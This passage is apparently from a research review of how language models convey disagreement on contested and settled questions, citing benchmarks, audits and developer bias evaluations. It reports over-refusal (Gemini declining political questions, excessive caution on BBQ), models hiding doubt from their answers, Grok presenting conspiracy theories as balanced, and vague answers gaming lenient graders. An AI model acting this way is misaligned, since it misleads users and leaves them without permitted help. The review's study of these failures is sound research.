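Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which two of the largest models gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the verifiable-reward model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model considered annotators' different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one right answer, encourages the verifiable-reward model's approach.

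The comparison is limited as evidence about the effects of training. It includes no base models, so it cannot rule out that preference training also made the RLHF models' predictions worse, though by less. The smaller DeepSeek models learned by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so they show the effect of verifiable rewards only indirectly. The prompts also asked explicitly about disagreement, and people shopping for a necklace seldom ask about that.

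### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies trained the same base model twice, once on pooled judgments and once on separated ones, and then measured how much disagreement each version conveyed. The comparisons that include a base model change several things at once. In the one that examines each training stage, most of the narrowing happens before preference training begins.

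A direct test would take two copies of the same supervised fine-tuned model and train both on the same prompts and responses, which annotators would rate separately for correctness and appeal. For one copy, the developer would combine the two ratings into a single score. For the other, the reward would depend on correctness for settled questions and, for contested ones, on how well the answer conveyed the known split in opinion. The developer would then test both copies on new questions of both kinds.

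Another copy should receive the separate ratings but no reward for conveying disagreement. Otherwise, an improvement might come from that reward rather than from separating correctness from taste. The supervised model needs testing too. If it already answered "Gold is better", and so did all the trained copies, the error more likely came from the example answers it had learned to imitate than from the pooling of judgments.

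## How deployed models answer contested questions

Without such an experiment, the answers of deployed models can still show whether false confidence occurs. They are evidence on the third claim in the chain, that confusion about how contested a question is affects a model's wording, but they don't show what caused the confusion. To judge whether an answer is too confident, researchers also need a measure of how contested the question is. Some rely on their own judgment that a dilemma is hard, while others have a record of how people or experts disagree.

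### Moral dilemmas

In MoralChoice, an early test, whether a scenario counts as contested depends on how it was designed. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes 687 clear scenarios, in which one action is favourable and the other isn't, and 680 ambiguous ones, in which both are unfavourable. In one ambiguous scenario, a driver who has badly injured a deer can leave it on the road or kill it to end its pain. In a clear scenario, reprinted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a lifeguard can rescue a struggling swimmer or ignore them.

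*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) tested 28 models on clear and ambiguous moral scenarios. Most chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were highly uncertain in the ambiguous ones, as a calibrated speaker would be. But some models had a clear preference in most of the ambiguous scenarios, and several small models, such as OpenAI's text-ada-001, were unusually uncertain even in the clear ones.

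Uncertainty here means that a model gave neither action a high probability, which doesn't guarantee that any single answer was hedged.

Later studies compared models with how people split, and the models look more overconfident by that standard. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how contested a question is by the proportion of people who chose each option. On an index of how often choices come close to an even split, people scored 0.6, while Claude 4.5 and GPT models scored 0.2 or less. These models were confident even where their preferences differed from the human consensus.

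*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a similar result from the Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas facing self-driving cars. Larger models leaned the same way as people overall, but their preferences were almost deterministic, while people's were graded. One would expect this if optimisation had turned a moderate majority into a near certainty, but supervised fine-tuning could produce the same pattern, since it accounted for most of the narrowing that Ziaei found in Tulu 3.

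*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise ambivalence within one person. It combined 345 high-stakes dilemmas with descriptions of a "Character A" who holds various views of the values at stake. The model had to decide whether Character A would find a certain action acceptable, answering yes, no or ambiguous. The right answer is "ambiguous" when the character endorses both sides equally, and yes or no when the character sees both sides but puts one first.

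The intended answers seem clear to people. Three annotators who didn't know the answers agreed almost perfectly (kappa of 0.985), and two other people scored 92.8% overall on a sample of 50 situations. The table shows how often five of the 14 models were right.

| Model | Character endorses both sides equally | Character puts one side first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 123B | 62.9% | 85.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.0% | 95.2% |
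| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 12.5% | 97.0% |

Random guessing would get 33% in both columns. A model that never answered "ambiguous" would get 0% in the first column and could get 100% in the second, and DeepSeek-3.1 came close to that.

Lee and colleagues report that models trained to reason at length generally did worse on ambivalent cases than other models from the same family, with Claude 4 Sonnet as an exception. GPT-5 scored 59.9%, compared with 24.1%, when the person described had favoured one side and then come to endorse both equally, so the lower score doesn't reflect a general inability to answer "ambiguous". An explicit change of mind may make the balance between the two values easier to detect.

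Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of their answers. One dilemma involves debiting a customer's account without consent to save someone's job. Qwen3-32B first reasoned that "maybe the answer is no", then that the character might see the debit as "a necessary evil". Its final answer was just "No", so a user who couldn't see the reasoning would not know about the doubt.

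*CLASH* shows that models often miss ambivalence described in a text. This is weaker than showing that they conceal public disagreement, because one person's ambivalence is different from disagreement among people. People can be evenly divided over a dilemma even when each of them is certain, and they can all feel torn about a choice but still make the same one.

All these tests also make the model pick from a short list. When models can write freely, they are often too neutral instead. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) used ten tasks that people disagree on, including questions like whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Models were often extremely neutral when they wrote answers, but not when they judged them. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), philosophers complained in interviews that models skirted questions and avoided judgments, and one called the models "boring".

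Neutrality isn't always right on a contested question. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* notes that developers in different regions may want a model to take a particular stance, and that people can disagree about whether a question counts as contested, such as whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures.

The same model might therefore look overconfident when a question forces it to choose and evasive when it can answer freely. Chatbot users mostly get free text, so the forced-choice results are less typical of what they read. But a user who demands a one-word verdict also forces a choice, and Cheng and colleagues found that users with personal questions usually want a verdict.

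### How sure climate experts are

Climate science offers a better measure of how contested a question of fact is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ends many statements in its reports with a confidence level, usually low, medium, high or very high. The level depends on the evidence and on how much experts agree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the level from 300 of these statements and asked models to guess it.

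Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time, GPT-4o 44.0% and the larger Llama 3 model 36.2%. Random guessing would get 25%, and three educated people without climate expertise got 36.2%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on thousands of other IPCC statements got 53.7%. Sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so the ranking of the best models is uncertain.

Most errors overestimated confidence. On a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high), guesses were too high by an average of 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for the larger Llama 3. Only the smaller Llama 3 had no upward bias. Lacombe and colleagues stress that models overestimated confidence mainly for statements rated "low" or "medium". This is partly inevitable, because any wrong guess about a "low" statement is too high, while no guess about a "very high" statement can be.

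The guesses also varied too little. In the best case reported, a model's average guess rose by only 0.36 of a step for each step up in the experts' confidence, or about one step over the three steps from low to very high. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern when models estimated their own accuracy.

Longer reasoning increased the overconfidence, at least up to a point. Lacombe and colleagues varied how many tokens (words or parts of words) Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to reason before answering. Its average guess was 6% above the experts' average with no reasoning and 21% above with 384 tokens. On a second dataset, of substances that a World Health Organization agency had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, the excess rose from 16% to 36%.

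Accuracy on the climate statements changed less regularly. It rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a short reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The paper's statement that longer reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration is therefore too simple, and it is based on one model.

Web search made a much larger difference, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3% and reducing its upward bias to 0.03. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models lacked evidence more than reasoning ability. However, the IPCC reports are online with the confidence levels printed in them, and the researchers don't describe excluding those pages from the search results, so the model may often have found the correct levels there.

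A chatbot that looks up how confident experts are can pass that on to the user. This works only where someone has recorded how much informed people agree. The IPCC has done this for climate change, but nobody has done it for which necklaces look good.

The wording of a statement can also reveal its confidence level. OpenAI's o3, asked to label all 300 statements at once, eventually wrote a short program that looked for certain words. The program chose high confidence for "very likely" and medium for "suggest", and got 40.7% right, more than the three non-experts. Some of the models' accuracy may therefore come from recognising cautious language, without any knowledge of the evidence. The models also only had to pick a label, so the test measures whether they know how contested a claim is, but not whether they would convey this in an ordinary answer.

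### A search for unhedged claims

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, from November 2026, describes an automated audit in which Gemini 3.5 Flash searched for topics on which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini stated disputed claims without hedging in ordinary answers. Gemini proposed a topic, wrote 20 questions about it, and used GPT-4o mini's answers to decide whether to continue with that topic or try another. Each search was limited to 600 questions.

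The instructions suggested areas such as nutrition, economics, psychology and the interpretation of history. One sample question was "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" A program counted each answer as unhedged if it contained no words from a list of hedging words. A topic qualified if the share of unhedged answers was significantly above 33%, the counterpart of the audit's 67% threshold for hedging.

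The audit's main method reported an average of 12.0 such patterns per search, and 11.7 of them held up in a repeat test with 100 new questions. If the repeat test also used the 33% baseline, a pattern needed about 42 unhedged answers out of 100 to pass. So GPT-4o mini regularly answers some kinds of disputed question without any of the listed hedges.

These counts don't show how common the behaviour is, because the search was designed to find it. A simpler method that spread its questions evenly over fixed categories produced 1.9 patterns per search, and none was confirmed. Unhedged answers may therefore be confined to fairly narrow topics. The researchers also asked GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits, which produced 7.5 patterns per search. On average, fewer than one of these was confirmed, so a model's account of when it hedges is a poor substitute for testing.

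The audit's measure of contestedness is also weak, because the auditing model decides which claims are disputed, with no survey of experts to check it against. Informed people might largely agree on some of the topics, and an answer without hedging would then be correct.

The hedge counter is also flawed, because it measures vocabulary more than calibration. It could count "Some historians blame drought and others blame invaders" as unhedged, since the sentence conveys disagreement without a word like "perhaps". It counts a long answer as hedged if a single listed word appears anywhere in it, even if that word has nothing to do with the disputed claim.

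### Repeated answers to questions of taste

Blumer, Kumar and Kleinberg (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied what models pick when they have to choose among several good options with no clear winner, as in "What should I name my child?" Models tended to have strong preferences that recurred when the researchers repeated the test, but seemingly unimportant changes to the question could radically change which options they preferred. The researchers assumed that the questions had no correct answer and didn't measure how people's answers vary.

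Someone who asks a model the same question five times and gets the same name each time might conclude that the model has good grounds for it, even though a slightly different question would have produced another name just as reliably.

The best-known evidence of repetition comes from Jiang and colleagues. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per model to each request. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, then compared the lists on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0.

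Jiang and colleagues found that language models often give similar responses to the same request, a convergence they call an "Artificial Hivemind". In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

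*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used, which was pairs of responses to different requests. Those pairs have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. But two responses to the same request share a subject and usually a length and style, whatever ideas they contain. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a response comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8.

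Among all of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs, 61% scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. This measure does show convergence, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

In their reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the main example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In 2,150 of the original study's responses, the figures were 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weaving.

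One metaphor dominated and many others were rare, which makes the models look more repetitive on this request than two equal clusters would. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates the general pattern. In a more cautious version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the clusters as "visually prominent regions" and warn that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

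Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so their answers might be nearly as repetitive as the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded the responses because they suspected language models had written most of them.

A model can give the same answer repeatedly without claiming that it is the only right one. If every model always compared time to a river, their answers would be monotonous, but the comparison doesn't imply that other metaphors are wrong. A model would show false confidence if it wrote that the river is the best metaphor for time and the others are mistaken.

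In the reanalysis, 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. These responses leave the choice to the reader, though they don't explicitly call it a matter of taste. They also account for much of the variety in the sample, so a model that offers alternatives can look both more diverse and less dogmatic.

### The same arguments, with less conviction

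Repetition and confidence can even move in opposite directions. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five models on the same public debates. The human essays included 1,039 short contributions to 195 debates in the *New York Times*. An LLM judge extracted each essay's main argument and decided which arguments substantially overlapped.

Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers took the same position, while others wrote about religious purification or how standards of hygiene differ between cultures.

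The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Every human writer counted separately, while each model was represented by one typical argument, which excluded its less typical ones. Newspaper editors who commission a debate presumably also look for contributors who will make different points. When Kim and colleagues asked models for a varied set of essays, 45% to 82% of the arguments were unique, depending on the model. Each model still covered only about half of the human arguments.

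For the 97 debates with two clear sides, an LLM judge also labelled how strongly each essay supported or opposed the proposition. Among the human writers, 49.7% were in favour and 43.1% against, which is a rough measure of how contested the propositions were.

| Stance | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for or against | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Weakly for or against | 16.7% | 27.2% |
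| Neutral or noncommittal | 7.2% | 9.4% |

The models made the same arguments as one another much more often than people did, but took strong stances less often. This counts against the idea that making similar arguments is itself a sign of false confidence. The models' supporting points were also more general and more hedged, while people more often relied on specific cases.

The table doesn't show that the models were well calibrated, though. Over 90% of their essays took a side on questions that divided the human writers almost evenly. Opinion essays are supposed to take a side, so this may reflect the genre more than the models. Invited opinion writers are also likely to have stronger views than most informed people, so they are a lenient standard for judging overconfidence. The stance labels are also rough. One of the researchers independently labelled 20 essays and agreed with the judge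 on 70% of them.

Automated scoring may reinforce models' tendency to repeat the same arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six evaluators, including reward models and LLM judges, and all six tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with rare ones. That preference could make models' arguments more alike without making the models state them more firmly.

### Asking whether a question is a matter of taste

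A model that answers "Gold is better" might be treating the question as factual, or it might be treating it as a matter of taste and picking an option. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking the model directly whether the question has a right answer and comparing the reply with its ordinary answer.

The closest existing task is labeling sentences as objective or subjective, as in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025). Under the task's instructions, a sentence is objective if it presents factual information, "even if the information is ...", and subjective if it reflects opinions, interpretations or evaluations. By this definition, "Seed oils cause inflammation" is objective and "Gold is better" is subjective, which matches the distinction between a disputed fact and a matter of taste.

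But the same instructions count speculation and expressions of uncertainty as subjective. "Seed oils may cause inflammation" could get the same label as "Gold is better", although the first expresses doubt about a fact and the second expresses a preference. A model could follow these instructions perfectly and still not distinguish questions that better evidence could settle from questions of taste.

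## How deployed models answer settled questions that people dispute

A chatbot that hedged every answer would do well on a test of only contested questions, but it would also say that people disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. That answer would be accurate about public opinion but misleading about the evidence, because almost no informed people dispute that humans are warming the climate. Cheon (2026) notes in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* that researchers have long warned that presenting settled science as a two-sided debate weakens the public's sense that scientists agree.

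Testing only contested questions can also mislead about models that hedge some of the time. Suppose model A hedges 80% of its answers to contested questions and 10% of its answers to settled ones, while model B hedges 95% and 60%. B looks better on contested questions alone, but A is much better at distinguishing the two kinds of question, because its rates differ by 70 points and B's by only 35. The difference is zero for a model that always hedges or never does. Researchers need to report both rates as well as the difference, because a model with rates of 70% and 0% has the same difference as one with rates of 100% and 30%, but the first fails to hedge some contested answers and the second hedges some settled ones.

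### Users who doubt the science

Cheon tested whether models respond with false balance when a user signals doubt. The concern comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to adjust their answers towards what a user seems to want to hear. The test covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and used three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

Some items concerned an established fact, such as that human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950. In others, the user asserted a common myth, which the model should correct. Cheon wrote each item in five wordings and combined it with a remark that made the user sound neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The concerned remark was a control to detect models that react to any engaged user, sceptical or not. Cheon also varied the framing of the question, which leaned towards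 scepticism, towards alarm or neither way. The paper reports 135,000 responses in total, but the conditions it lists multiply to 202,500.

An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 3 for false balance and for fidelity to the consensus. False balance scores stayed near the bottom of the scale and fidelity scores near the top, however sceptical the user was. These scores are the study's most direct evidence that the models seldom treated the three subjects as open, even before anyone pushed them. Because the scores hardly varied, Cheon counted phrases that assert the consensus, phrases that hedge and phrases that present two sides.

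| Model | Cheon's name for the response | Change in assertive phrases with a strongly sceptical user | Change in assertiveness score over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Reactive assertion | +0.119 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | Surface hedging | +0.054 | −0.22 |
| Mistral | Non-response | +0.002 | +0.17 |

In the single-message tests on climate, Llama nearly tripled its use of assertive phrases, from 0.066 to 0.185 on Cheon's index, while its use of hedging and two-sided phrases did not noticeably increase. Qwen also became more assertive, but in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. The concerned remark had no effect on any of the three models.

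More assertive phrases might reflect a change in style but not in position. To check this, Cheon showed a judge pairs of Llama's answers to the same item, one to a neutral user and one to a strongly sceptical user, and asked which asserted the consensus more strongly. The judge picked the answer to the sceptic in 63.6% of pairs, which is more than chance would explain but far from all of them. The check can't fully separate style from position, because emphatic wording can itself make an answer seem to assert the consensus more strongly.

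The "wrong reasons" in the title refer mainly to Mistral. Cheon trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The best probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Both Mistral and Qwen would pass a test of behaviour alone, but Cheon concludes that Mistral held its position because it largely failed to detect the user's doubt, while Qwen detected the doubt and held its position anyway.

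The evidence for this explanation is thin. The margins of error imply only 50 examples per model, and with too little data a probe can miss information that is there. Mistral also became more assertive over a five-turn conversation, which suggests it could detect scepticism. Cheon attributes this to a threshold that sustained doubt eventually crosses. Cheon also put Llama's internal activity from a neutral prompt into its processing of a sceptical one. This restored the neutral behaviour in half the cases, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

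This firmness also had exceptions. With a strongly sceptical user, Llama rebutted climate myths more assertively (+0.133) but vaccine myths less assertively (−0.050). Qwen responded almost the same way on both topics. Over five turns of growing doubt about climate science, Llama stated facts less firmly (−0.38) but corrected myths more firmly (+0.50), though Cheon warns that these figures rest on few items. Even the worst of these results is not false balance, because a less assertive rebuttal of a vaccine myth is still a rebuttal.

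The study included no base models, so it can't show whether preference training made the models' answers firm. The three models it tested are also much smaller and older than those most people use now.

### Seven chatbots on conspiracy theories

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) found false balance, mostly in one company's product. In November 2024 they put questions about nine conspiracy theories to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of xAI's Grok-2 Mini, the ordinary one and a jokey "Fun Mode". Five of the theories were old, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and four came from recent news, such as the claim that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton.

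The researchers wrote the questions as a "casually curious" person might ask them. Some were neutral, and others, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", assumed the conspiracy theory was true. The researchers coded each answer for ten features. One was "bothsidesing", or presenting a conspiracy theory and authoritative information as equals. Two coders agreed almost perfectly on this feature (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

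When asked about a conspiracy theory, all seven systems tended to call it one and counter it with facts. Perplexity did so most consistently. Both versions of Grok often gave both sides, Fun Mode more so than the ordinary version. Asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, Fun Mode replied that the truth, "much like dark matter, remains elusive". Asked about 9/11, Grok said it had debunked the "inside job" theory and then listed websites that promote it.

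Gemini was the only system that refused often, giving stock replies to 36 questions, typically that it couldn't help with elections and politics at the moment. FitzGerald and colleagues double-coded 63 answers, about 10% of the total, which implies that each system got roughly 90 questions and that Gemini refused about 40% of them. Refusing doesn't present a settled question as open, but it also gives the user no reason to doubt the false claim.

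These two patterns probably result more from product decisions than from confusion about how contested the questions were. xAI designed Fun Mode to be "edgy", and FitzGerald and colleagues infer that Google deliberately made Gemini avoid political risk. Even Fun Mode didn't give both sides when a question falsely linked Israel to 9/11. A model can therefore give a falsely balanced answer without having learned it from annotators who mixed taste with correctness.

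The assassination of John F. Kennedy was the exception among topics, because all the systems presented several theories as possible and remained largely noncommittal. FitzGerald and colleagues list the theory that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald was behind the killing as comprehensively debunked, but they also suggest that the answers reflect the many questions that remain open. Whether the answers were falsely balanced depends on which of these descriptions is right. The coding was also strict. In one example of bothsidesing, ChatGPT 4 Mini mentioned the CIA in its first sentence but later said there was no concrete evidence that the agency was involved.

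FitzGerald and colleagues, like Cheon, found no sign that models give way to a user who leans towards the false view. The systems countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones, and were noncommittal in 14% and 18%, respectively. The audit included no follow-up questions, so it didn't test whether the answers would change if a user persisted.

Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a newer, similar test in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots were better than search engines at not repeating the stories uncritically, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

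### Developers' tests of political even-handedness

Developers have mostly tested whether models treat one political side better than the other, which is a different fault. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing political positions, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about what research supports a view.

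A Claude model grades the answers on three measures. *Even-handedness* is whether both answers in a pair are equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. *Opposing perspectives* is whether an answer acknowledges the other side. *Refusals* counts the requests the model turns down.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness at 97%, followed by Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers. Llama 4 refused most often, 9% of the time.

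Anthropic checked its Claude grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement, since the six scores average 89.5% and two graders who each passed that share of pairs at random would agree about 81% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that only said an issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, without addressing the request. The Claude grader marked these answers down. With a lenient grader, a model could raise its score by giving everyone the same vague answer.

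OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles, from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist;
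- refusing without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Emotionally charged questions produced most of the bias, and the liberal ones had the largest effect. OpenAI estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual answers show signs of political bias, partly because few users ask politically slanted questions. The third fault, stating opinions as the model's own, is the closest to false confidence and was among the three most common.

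More recent Claude models have scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3%, up from 94.9% for its predecessor. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, reports that three Claude 5.5 models reached 99% in October. In the site's own smaller test, a judge from outside Anthropic rated two of them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs. A score of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

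### Whether rewarding balance creates false balance

None of these scores separates disputed values from established facts. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Democrats and Republicans rated the political slant of models' answers to questions such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A balanced answer suits that question because, as a researcher on the study notes, people may agree on the basic facts and still disagree about which values matter most.

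*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, which criticises a report on ChatGPT's politics, argues that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to be harmful, and that most Republicans used to cite this evidence proudly. On this view, a model that keeps reporting the evidence starts to look partisan when a party changes its position. A developer who then trained the model to look neutral would be training it to misreport the evidence.

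A high score for even-handedness could conceal that a model argues as strongly for false claims as for true ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that the evidence clearly refutes one side in one out of ten pairs of opposing claims. A model that handled values fairly and facts accurately would give unequal evidence in those pairs. A grader who looked for equal evidence would fail those answers, and the model would score 90%. A model that made an equally strong case for every claim, true or false, would score 100%.

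This applies to the real tests only to the extent that their prompts involve settled facts, and neither developer reports how many do. Many of Anthropic's prompts ask for a persuasive essay or a funny story, and a user who requests a one-sided essay knows that it is one-sided. Mythos 5.1 scored higher because it handled humorous stories and requests to persuade more fairly, so the increase is not a sign that it had become vaguer about facts.

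Anthropic and OpenAI both limit when a model should present several sides. Anthropic wants Claude to remain factually accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI does not count factual disagreement as dismissing a user's view, and it requires coverage of several sides only where those sides are legitimate. Both developers state this limit in their instructions, but it does not appear in their results. OpenAI's grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and treating a settled question as open is not one of the five faults it checks for. A model could therefore become more falsely balanced and keep or even improve its score.

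Scores for perceived slant have the same weakness, since readers can see an accurate answer as partisan. They can also differ sharply from the developers' scores. In the Stanford study, both Democrats and Republicans rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, although Grok 4 had one of the highest scores on Anthropic's test. The studies may have tested different versions of Grok, but a model can also treat paired requests even-handedly and still give individual answers that seem slanted.

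### Both errors in the same models

Some studies put both kinds of question to the same models. The tests with clear and ambiguous moral dilemmas did so, but made models choose from a short list. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked models about factual topics, such as physics, and about matters of opinion. The prompts called for a yes or a no, and the models nearly always gave one. The share of balanced answers ranged from 0 to 11% across topics and models and was usually zero.

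On matters of opinion, the models tended to argue only for the answer they had given, which resembles false confidence. The exceptions were abortion and LGBT rights, where they tended to avoid a direct answer. The models did not show false balance on factual topics, but the prompt demanded a yes or a no, which makes false balance unlikely. This is therefore weak evidence that they would avoid it in ordinary conversation.

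The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which measures social bias, comes closer to a fair two-sided test. In one of its examples, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model has to say which of them was forgetful. The first version of the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that it can't be determined. The second version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some members' names. Anthropic's *System Card* gives the accuracy of four models on each version.

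| Model | Text doesn't give the answer | Text gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% |

The models look almost equally good on the first version alone, but on the second they missed between 10% and 28% of the answers that were in the text. At least some of these errors came from excessive caution. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to say that the answer couldn't be determined when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

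BBQ measures whether a model distinguishes texts that support an answer from texts that don't. The same design would work for disagreement among people if researchers replaced the two versions of each text with questions on which they had measured how opinion divides among informed people, and let the models answer in their own words. BBQ itself doesn't test how models handle such disagreement, because a model could get every question right and still tell a user that gold is better than silver.

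## Training rewards that record disagreement

Reward models that give each response a single score mostly failed to capture disagreement among annotators, so Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict both a score and how much opinions of the response vary. In principle, these models can distinguish a response that everyone mildly likes from one that some people love and others dislike.

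### A mean and a spread for each response

Zhang and colleagues treat the reward for a response as a normal distribution, or bell curve, across annotators. The model predicts its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, the spread. For two responses A and B, the difference between an annotator's two rewards then also follows a bell curve:

> mean of the difference = μ(A) − μ(B)
>
> variance of the difference = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

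ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. It is usually high for similar responses, because people who like one tend to like the other, and a high correlation makes the difference between the rewards vary less. During training, the researchers set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant.

Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. The area under the curve between two cut-offs is the predicted share of annotators who would choose the label for that range. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares are close to the shares in all the annotators' labels.

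The table shows three invented pairs of responses, all with ρ = 0. The average gap is 1 point in the first two pairs, but σ is 0.5 for each response in the first and 1.5 for each in the second. In the third pair, the average gap is 0.25 points and σ is 0.5 for each response.

| Predicted label | Gap 1, small spread | Gap 1, large spread | Gap 0.25, small spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 24% | 41% | 4% |
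| A slightly better | 52% | 19% | 32% |
| Tie | 22% | 17% | 49% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 12% | 14% |
| B significantly better | under 0.1% | 12% | 1% |

Hardly anyone prefers B when the spread is small, but 24% do when it is large, and half of those prefer it strongly. The average gap is the same in both cases.

In both the third pair and the pair with the large spread, 71% of the annotators who pick a side pick A. A Bradley-Terry model that ignored ties would learn the same gap between the scores of A and B for both pairs, even though half the annotators are indifferent about the third pair and many hold strong, opposite views about the other.

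To find divisive pairs, the researchers subtract a multiple of the two spreads from the gap between the means. The pairs with the lowest results are the most likely to divide people. If the multiple is 1, the three pairs score 0, −2 and −0.75, so the pair with the large spread ranks as the most divisive. If the multiple is 0, only the gap counts, and the near-tie wrongly ranks as the most divisive.

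### How well the spread detects a split

Zhang and colleagues measured how often each model ranked the response that annotators chose higher than the alternative. They also measured how well each model detected diverging preferences, using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
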